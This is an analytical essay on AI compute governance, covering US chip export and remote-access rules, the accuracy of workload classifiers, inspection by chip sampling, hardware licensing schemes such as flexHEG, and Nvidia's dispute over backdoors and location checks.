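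Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter must file a report instead. Data centres that already serve companies from the listed countries must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. BIS will review the remote-access applications case by case.

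The deadline looks tight for BIS's depleted licensing staff. If an application takes 62 days, the average for 2025, the data centre would have to apply by 17 December. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, but BIS has to process the licences.

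The exemptions reduce the number of applications but may also create work for BIS. A Chinese online retailer can rent chips without a remote-access licence if it uses them to run a "commercial recommender system", which chooses the products or posts a user sees. BIS may then have to find out whether the retailer is also using the chips to train a language model. The rule formally repeals the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, but this saves no work because BIS never enforced that system.

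The rule almost certainly adds to BIS's workload. Providers' records could make the new work easier, since an operator can use them to show how many chips each customer had. But BIS has no automatic access to the records of a data centre in Malaysia, and an operator that wants to hide a customer won't volunteer them.

### How good is workload classification?

Workload classification could help with the retailer, and with any customer whose total compute is high enough for a large training run. Ansari and *Governing Through the Cloud* both cite the best-known result, 95% accuracy. Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment tested something else.

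The data came from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 AI training jobs that the researchers ran on Nvidia V100 chips, which are much older than the H100. They labelled each job with the neural network it used, out of 26 types in ten families. About 42% of the jobs used a single family of image-processing networks, and the only language models were BERT and a smaller version of it, both tiny by current standards.

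In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then trained software to recognise the networks from seven readings per chip, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They split each recording into short windows and calculated the average and variation of each reading in each window. Their best classifiers identified the right network at least 95% of the time.

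All of these jobs were AI training, so the software wasn't tested on distinguishing training from a weather simulation or a chatbot answering users. The result is encouraging because it shows that different networks leave recognisable traces in a chip's readings, but it doesn't give the error rate a regulator would need.

The 95% figure may be too high even for the task the researchers set. The 19,481 recordings include several from each job that used several chips. Weiss and colleagues split the recordings between training and testing without keeping each job's recordings together, so the software could have been trained on a recording from one chip and tested on a recording from another chip in the same job.

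More recent experiments are closer to what a regulator needs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software classified five-second recordings as training, running a finished model or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Workloads are harder to identify in a data centre because thousands of chips draw power at once.

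In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole facility. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their software looks for that rhythm in readings taken at least twice a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of other jobs.

Researchers have also begun to test classifiers on deliberately disguised training jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes 59 such jobs, and Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of the best-hidden runs after a day of monitoring, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

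### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose, as in the earlier example of false alarms, that the software is looking for 100 training runs among 10,000 large jobs a year. Suppose also that staff need 20 hours to clear each flag by contacting the provider, questioning the customer and reading the logs. The 20 hours is a guess. One employee works 1,600 hours a year, as in the estimate for location checks.

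| Detection method | Real flags | False flags | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 5% | 95 | 495 | 7.4 |
| Catches 96%, false alarms on 1% | 96 | 99 | 2.4 |
| Catches 87%, false alarms on 0.1% | 87 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 5%, applied only to 400 jobs with enough compute | 95 | 15 | 1.4 |

The last row combines a mediocre classifier with the billing records. If the records show that only 400 of the 10,000 jobs used enough compute to reach the threshold, only 300 unregulated jobs are left for the classifier to flag by mistake. The combination works almost as well as the most precise classifier in the table, and it needs only data that providers already have. A regulator should count compute first and classify only the jobs that reach the threshold.

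Having developers declare their training runs in advance would reduce the work further, but it would make the remaining flags less reliable. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk described "preregistration", in which developers would tell the regulator what they intended to train and which safety tests they planned. Software could then match flags to declared runs. If 90 of the 95 real flags in the first row matched a declaration, staff would be left with 5 undeclared runs and 495 false alarms. Only one in a hundred of the cases they opened would be a violation, so they might well stop taking the flags seriously.

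A cloud provider could clear many flagged jobs before they reached the regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers ask customers what a large job is for, check the answer with a classifier and follow up when the result is unclear. A provider already knows its customers and machines, so this is probably faster than having officials ask. But the provider earns money from the customers it questions, so the regulator would need some staff to check that it was questioning them seriously.

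### What providers' records miss

The largest gap in cloud providers' records is training that companies run in their own data centres. Google and Meta, for example, train models on chips they own. Any bill for the compute then comes from the same company that declares the total. A regulator can demand the company's internal records, but they don't provide an independent check.

A power meter could provide an independent check, because an outside party can install and read it. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for operators the regulator doesn't trust. Someone would still have to install the meters, protect them from tampering and investigate any alarms.

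A customer could also start a run with one provider and continue it with another, so that each provider's records showed a total far below the threshold. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones to avoid being reported to the authorities. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute used, because someone who rents 20,000 chips stands out from the first day, even if they leave soon after.

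The regulator could also add up the totals from different providers. It would need reports on customers well below the threshold, because a customer who split its computing among providers would not have a large total at any one of them. Ansari cites a proposal for warnings when a customer passes set fractions of a threshold. With a warning at one tenth, a customer would have to use at least ten providers to reach the threshold without triggering any. But the regulator would receive many more reports, mostly about customers who never come close to the threshold.

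Adding up the totals works only if the providers know the customer by the same name or can trace different names to the same owner. Providers collect company details, bank account details, identity documents and the internet addresses from which customers log in. Someone determined to hide can fake much of this or use a front company, as people allegedly did in the Super Micro case.

Banks investigate risky customers through "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests the same for customers who want enough chips to train a leading model. There are few such customers, so providers could investigate each one, but people would have to do most of the work. The November rule depends heavily on this work. If a Chinese parent company conceals its ownership of a Singaporean subsidiary, an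 exact count of the subsidiary's chips won't show that the subsidiary needs a licence.

### Shavit's proposal to sample chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that could also cover companies' own data centres. Instead of relying on a provider's records, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for evidence of the training they had done. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

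The evidence would be pieces of the model itself. A neural network consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. The proposal has four steps:

1. At random times, firmware on each chip copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage and computes a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The chip keeps the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
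2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" for each model, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of everything the company owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the transcript that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors test whether that training would really have produced those weights, and whether it broke a rule.

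A developer can't easily invent a harmless transcript afterwards, because it would have to lead to the same weights. It also can't secretly sell a chip, because inspectors may ask to see that chip next. Ideally, the method would use encryption and other safeguards so that inspectors didn't have to see the developer's data or code.

The sample can be small because a large run uses many chips and inspectors need to find only one of them. If a fraction *q* of the company's chips hold incriminating evidence, the probability that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

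Shavit considers a limit of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and a company with 100,000 H100s. Even at full speed, a run of that size would need about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total, to finish in a year. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving them at least once in a month. Each randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of revealing the run. The chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.962⁶⁰, or about 10%, so checking five chips a month for a year catches the run about 90% of the time.

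This method works only if the run goes well past the limit, because weights saved before the run crosses the limit don't prove a violation. The calculation covers a run that reaches at least twice the limit. To catch a run at 10²⁶ operations, a regulator would have to design its sampling around half that number, which would roughly double the sample. Using fewer chips over a longer period barely helps the developer, since inspectors then have more months to find one of the chips.

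A company with 100,000 chips might need only one inspector for its sixty checks a year, since one of BIS's overseas officers appears to do about that many. But the number of checks needed rises quickly with smaller runs and larger stocks of chips. For runs of about 10²⁵ operations, the same company would need 771 checks a year.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to look for runs of that size worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. Faster chips mean more checks, because a run uses fewer chips and is therefore harder to find. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. With 50 million chips, it would take about 1,160 inspectors. With 10 million chips and a limit of 10²⁷ operations, it would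 take two or three.

The estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector is the weakest part of this calculation. It is plausible if companies send servers to a central inspection site, or if one data centre holds many of the chosen chips. But at BIS's pace of 65 checks per officer, 232,000 separate visits would take about 3,600 people. The estimate also excludes the engineers who would test the transcripts. Rerunning all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so the engineers would need a reliable way to check only parts of it.

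Several problems were unsolved when Shavit published the proposal. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. The register also has to be nearly complete, or a company could train on chips that inspectors don't know about. If several companies each contributed a small share of their chips to one run, inspectors would have to sample all the companies' chips as if one company owned them.

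The firmware would also need to distinguish training a neural network from other work, such as modelling the climate. Shavit had no reliable method for this and proposed leaving some chips unmonitored until one existed. Recent work on classification may help, but a company that could choose which chips to leave unmonitored would choose the ones it wanted to hide.

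## Chips that meter their own use and enforce a licence

A cloud provider's records cover only its own customers, and Shavit's sampling method needs inspectors to examine chips. A more ambitious approach is to have each chip count its own work and stop when it has used up an allowance from the regulator. Nobody would then have to work out the total from bills, and a smuggled chip would stop working once its allowance ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

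Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. Its owner can download the licence on another machine and load it by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an option for governments that face less-trusted buyers or a much greater risk from AI.

### A licence for 10²⁶ operations

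Suppose a regulator permits one training run of 10²⁶ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, such as an H100, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second at 40% utilisation, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The run therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days, for example.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how a chip could handle such an allowance using only firmware. With weekly licences, the process would go roughly like this:

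1. The developer applies, listing the identity number of every chip and the purpose of the run. The regulator's staff decide whether to allow it.
2. The regulator's software writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for a week. The software signs the file with the regulator's secret key.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
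4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. The developer asks for the next week's licences, and the regulator grants or refuses them. After 14 weeks the chips have used 98% of the total, and a last, smaller licence covers the final two days.

The regulator would issue 435,000 licences for this one run, but software would do nearly all the work. If an official spent two hours reviewing each of the 15 batches, the run would take 30 hours of staff time. Fifty such runs a year would take 1,500 hours, slightly less than one full-time job.

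Short licences also let a regulator stop a run quickly. If the regulator refused a weekly renewal, a developer with no unused licences saved up could use at most another 7% of the total. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chips provide signed proof that the old ones have been used up.

The chip has to store the serial numbers of used licences where the owner can't erase them, or the owner could load the same licence repeatedly. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence used one bit, five years of weekly licences would use 260 bits. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence that contains that number.

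A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, so the regulator has to issue the unused amount again. If 1% of the 29,000 chips restarted each day, the regulator would receive 290 requests a day. Software could approve them, but a dishonest owner could let a chip use most of its allowance, switch it off and claim that it had used very little. To detect this, the regulator would need a signed meter reading from shortly before the restart.

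Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them. The paper's sample licence covers 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 would use in about six days. But cycles measure time, not operations, so the regulator has to guess the utilisation, as it does with cloud bills. A licence for 2.9 million chip-days permits 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation and 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%. To be certain that nobody exceeded 10²⁶, the regulator would have to assume 100% and license only 1.16 million chip-days. An honest developer running at 40% would then have to stop less than halfway through its run.

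A more serious problem is that this kind of licence applies to a chip rather than a training run. A company with licences for two runs of 10²⁶ operations could combine the chips and train one model with twice as much compute, and every meter would still be correct. The meters would also be correct if a company got licences to answer customers' questions and used the chips for training instead.

### Thousands of security blocks on one chip

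Firmware checks the licence in one place, so an attacker has to defeat only one check. A common method is to disturb the chip's power supply just as it verifies a signature, which can make the chip skip the verification.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data across the chip, and has its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip starts. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations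 fail.

An owner who took the chip apart would find no secret, because the blocks contain only the regulator's public key. To use the chip without a licence, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and do the same to every other chip.

The blocks take up little silicon. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 tight, since each block would also need protection against power disturbances and against attackers who measure its electricity use. But even blocks five times as large would use 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

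Ansari thinks the main weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof shell around them. Petrie relies on the number of blocks instead, and aims to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips rather than just one. That seems the right standard for a compute cap, since a handful of unlocked chips can't train a leading model.

The regulator's own signing key is a less obvious danger. A thief who copied it could unlock every chip, and if the regulator lost every copy, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together, so each party needs trustworthy people to guard its share.

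### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A second chip could do the monitoring. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can check them against agreed rules and block any that break them. The paper is the first part of a three-part study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned and published in 2025.

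Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. When the sensors detect a break-in, the system erases the secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a way to count the compute behind a particular model, which a meter on each chip can't do. Each guarantee processor would keep a list of every chip that contributed to the data it holds, with the number of operations each has performed. When it sends data to another chip, it would send the list too. The recipient would merge the two lists and keep the higher figure for each chip.

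A list is necessary because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If both kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If both kept a list of operations by chip, A would count its own 2,000 only once and get the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips usually exchange.

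A developer could still cheat by training a model up to the limit, exporting it, and bringing it back disguised as ordinary data to start a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch for it, which takes staff, or that the system could hold new data for a fixed period before chips could use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. The delay would also apply to honest developers with new data that no auditor had approved.

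FlexHEG needs more of a chip's resources than the security blocks do. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or roughly 0.5% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take more, the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. As a rough guess, they treat an extra cost of up to 5% as acceptable where regulations require the system.

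The enclosure is the weakest part. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release that heat and still keep tools out. Technicians also need to open it to replace broken parts, which looks like an attack. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for tamper resistance, and these were specialised security processors, not AI chips. They think a determined state could probably break into even the best enclosures. An attacker who gets inside has to defeat only one processor, instead of thousands of blocks.

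### Using counters that chips already have

The H100 already counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and data transfers, mainly to help engineers find out why a program is slow. Ansari cites a proposal, from a study by the research organisation RAND, to add a limit set by a licence to these counters. A chip that reached its limit would drop to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has sold a similar service, which unlocks extra features on processors its customers have already bought.

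Metering use with Nvidia's existing counters would need very little new silicon, but it would be the easiest design to cheat. Firmware can access the counters, and Nvidia built them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and flexHEG for international agreements.

A cooperative cloud provider already has billing records, so on-chip usage counters would mostly make an existing estimate more accurate. They would add far more in a developer's own data centre, but there the regulator would rely on a weak meter held by the company it regulates. Fear of prosecution may be enough to deter a large company from tampering, since many of its employees could report it.

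### How close the designs are to working

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing compute, based on the published research. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari chose the lower rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud records, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries |
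| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches, proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, were among the least mature. The mechanisms that work today mostly help a government monitor companies in its own territory. On-site inspection is an exception, since arms-control inspectors have long used it.

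Ansari cites a 2024 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, which estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies started now, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range using a different method. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training leading models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will make it cheaper to keep the checks up to date, but better programming won't make customers replace their chips any sooner.

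Progress towards a prototype has been slow. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the idea, predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail. A year later, Ansari still listed flexHEG and on-chip metering as having no working prototypes.

The most relevant work since then is a simulation study from July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, in which Ma and Forzani tested ways to slow a chip down by restricting its memory system. On a simulated Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The extra circuitry came to fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, a negligible amount. This suggests that making chips slow down when their licence expires would add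 little to their cost. But Ma and Forzani tested calculations for running a finished model, not for training one, and they left it to others to decide what should trigger the slowdown. They also wrote that enforcement mechanisms were still mostly policy proposals, not buildable designs.

Getting chip companies to cooperate would probably be harder than paying for the work. The companies own the designs, and their chips accept only firmware that they have signed. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the checking software add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, before manufacturing and integration. They put the cost of a major project at $10 million to $100 million. By comparison, BIS wants to add 370 enforcement posts, which it would have to pay for every year.

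### Chips already sold

The security blocks and a built-in guarantee processor have to be added at the factory, but a firmware update can add licensing to existing chips if they accept only signed firmware and have "rollback protection", a counter that prevents a return to an older version. The H100 appears to have both features. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and that companies could deploy the system within a year.

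The owner still has to install the update, and until then the chip can keep running without a meter. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or make updating a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. The purchase condition would put pressure on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not on a smuggler.

Smuggled chips are a large exception. If smugglers did move 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and each was as fast as an H100, those chips could carry out 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

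Old chips make up a shrinking share of total computing power. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide only a sixteenth of the total in 40 months, even if none broke. But any 29,000 of them could still complete the run in the example. Metering new chips could therefore limit the largest runs in the 2030s, but a fixed cap of 10²⁶ would remain easy to evade. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the most compute-intensive AI development.

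New equipment could also make existing chips easier to monitor. Petrie and Aarne think the best candidate is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Large training runs have to send data through these cards, and a company can replace a card without redesigning the AI chip. They estimate such a system could be in use within two to four years if it is easy to integrate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one version of flexHEG could be ready to retrofit in less than two years.

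Installing the device on a million chips, at eight chips per server, would involve 125,000 servers. If replacing and sealing the equipment took half an hour per server, which is a guess, the job would take 62,500 hours, or a year's work for about 39 people. The owners' technicians could do it, but the regulator would need to watch at least some of the work, because an owner who wanted to cheat would start by installing the device badly.

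### The work these designs leave to people

The 2024 flexHEG memo makes the strongest version of the claim that hardware could replace a regulator's staff. It says the technology would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and "even human inspections". If every chip enforced the rules perfectly, it wouldn't matter who owned the chips or where they were.

Petrie and colleagues withdrew it for early versions a year later. One of them, David Dalrymple, had come up with the original concept. They concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in hardware without long experience of using it, so occasional inspections would probably be necessary. Those inspections would require the registry, because inspectors need to know where to go. Some rules also depend on facts that a chip can't measure, such as the user's intent. The same calculations can find a weakness in a computer system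 whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

Inspectors would spend part of their time checking seals, but they could check a random sample at each site. If a company had broken into 5% of its enclosures, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those, however large the site. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about ten hours. Doing this once a year at each of 500 data centres would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff, plus travel. This estimate assumes that inspectors can recognise a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, and recommend adding cameras and other protections.

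Other checks need rarer skills. Petrie would have experts take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits to check that nobody altered the security blocks during manufacturing. When the guarantee processor can't judge a training run automatically, engineers would have to read the logs, and Petrie and Aarne warn that this could take skilled people a lot of time. They suggest that a language model running inside the data centre could read the logs instead, which would keep trade secrets in the building. A better model could later recheck old logs, which might discourage a company from relying on a trick that fools only the current model.

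Meters can't help with a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what companies declare. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

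The three layers that depend on people need the least preparation, but they may not work well, since a loyal employee may keep quiet and a good liar may get through an interview. But the paper predicts that states could get around the equipment until researchers solve a long list of problems. It sets a high standard because it assumes a government determined to cheat. A domestic regulator could manage with weaker equipment and fewer layers, because it can demand documents and search buildings, and most of the companies it regulates want to stay in business.

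Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras in known data centres straight away, while most of the technical methods need years of research. Inspectors' workload could also grow, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may need to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Six sites of that size could together carry out the run in the example.

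### Who may change the rules

A regulator will need to change the rules in the chips, if only because methods improve. Ansari notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, so a developer can make a model considerably more capable while the chips' meters record little additional use. Someone has to notice when a limit has stopped being useful and choose a new one.

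Petrie and Aarne propose that chips accept a change to their rules only if enough of a fixed group of parties sign it, for example five out of seven. A small change might need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. To stop owners from ignoring changes, each new licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a new rule by up to that long.

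The same group could control the licences themselves. Under the "pause button" proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body would set each chip's quota and approve or refuse renewals according to the current risk. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents in a similar way, concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority.

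Chips that enforce a licence give very few people a great deal of power. An official can shut down a working data centre within days by refusing to renew its licence, whereas refusing an export licence blocks only one shipment. The company would want reasons and a quick appeal, so the regulator would need lawyers and technical experts on call. It would also need a second team to make sure nobody misused the key. Foreign buyers would have even more reason to worry, since the key could belong to another country's government.

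## The backdoor dispute over Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold there could be tracked or secretly accessed. No law required such features. American politicians had only proposed location checks, but that was enough to make a foreign government suspicious or give it an excuse. Nvidia publicly rejected backdoors and kill switches. Less than sixteen months later, it made a location tool compulsory for some customers.

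### From the first bills to the summons

The idea had support from both parties in Congress. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring tracking technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that "the technology to do it already exists", according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

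Not all the proposals depended on technology. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated 15 July, allowed an American company that kept its chips under secure and continuous control to certify that they were all accounted for, instead of using pings or audits. The White House had also recommended location checks, but in early August the Taipei Times (2025) noted that there was still no formal rule or technical requirements.

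China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia after Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, officials were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" features and asked about backdoors, which are hidden ways around a product's normal security controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China was promoting its own chipmakers at the time, so it may have summoned Nvidia partly for commercial reasons.

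### Nvidia's refusal

The following week, Nvidia published a longer answer in English and Chinese. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* identifies the post's author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Nvidia meant the post to reassure Chinese customers, but also used it to urge American politicians not to require the features that the company had denied putting in its chips.

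In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber points out that the company's processors also run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to operate it could turn off other people's machines. Engineers normally protect systems with several layers of security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

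This is a good argument against kill switches, but the bill didn't require one, as Export Compliance Daily noted in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Reber was much less hostile to software tracking. He wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user" are not backdoors, and he approved of monitoring tools that customers knowingly install. A location check that the owner chose to run would fit that description.

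### What changed by late 2026

Nvidia announced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, but the industry still opposed a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. As a cosponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in this account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes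 Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the US. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg, which described the wider compliance programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also supported legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis.

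Nvidia has accepted some, but not all, of what it rejected in 2025. It dropped its condition that software like Fleet Intelligence be optional, but it has not announced any plan to use the tool to disable chips. A cloud company in Malaysia can presumably still refuse the tool, but only if it can manage without new Nvidia chips.

Congress was not satisfied. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

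Congressman Foster wants to go further. In the new year, he intends to propose licences for operating advanced chips, with a system that would verify a chip's licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to the remote parking brake. Opponents who feared that location checks would lead to outside control can now cite a specific plan.

### The Clipper Chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It was meant to protect private communications while letting the authorities read them when necessary. The chip relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps the keys needed to decrypt messages. According to Nvidia, researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, the stored keys were a central target for attackers, and users lost confidence in a product with a known backdoor.

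The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees that the Clipper Chip was a bad idea and says the government abandoned it after a fierce backlash. But it argues that location checks differ from it in three ways.

Its best argument is that the Clipper Chip gave access to private messages, whereas a location check doesn't read the customer's data. The signed reply a chip sends during a location check contains nothing about the model the customer is training.

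The Fund also argues that the Clipper Chip required new hardware, while a location check could be added with a software update. This makes the check cheaper and easier to remove, but not necessarily safer. A later update could add something else, so the chip's owner still needs to know who can approve updates.

Finally, the Clipper Chip was a classified programme with secret algorithms, while companies would run the location checks themselves under a public law. This is an important difference in who controls the system, but Nvidia's firmware could still be secret.

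Nvidia's worry about a central target is still reasonable. The company's signing keys are already such a target, and location checks would give smugglers and foreign intelligence agencies another reason to steal them. The Clipper comparison is stronger for chips that need a licence to run, because someone other than the owner could stop them from working.

### Whom a regulator has to trust

An official can visit a data centre to count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the export licence. Accepting a signed report from the data centre instead means trusting people who may never have been there. One company may fill several of the roles below, as Nvidia does.

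| Whom the regulator trusts | If it makes a mistake | If it lies | If someone hacks it | If it goes offline | Human check that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
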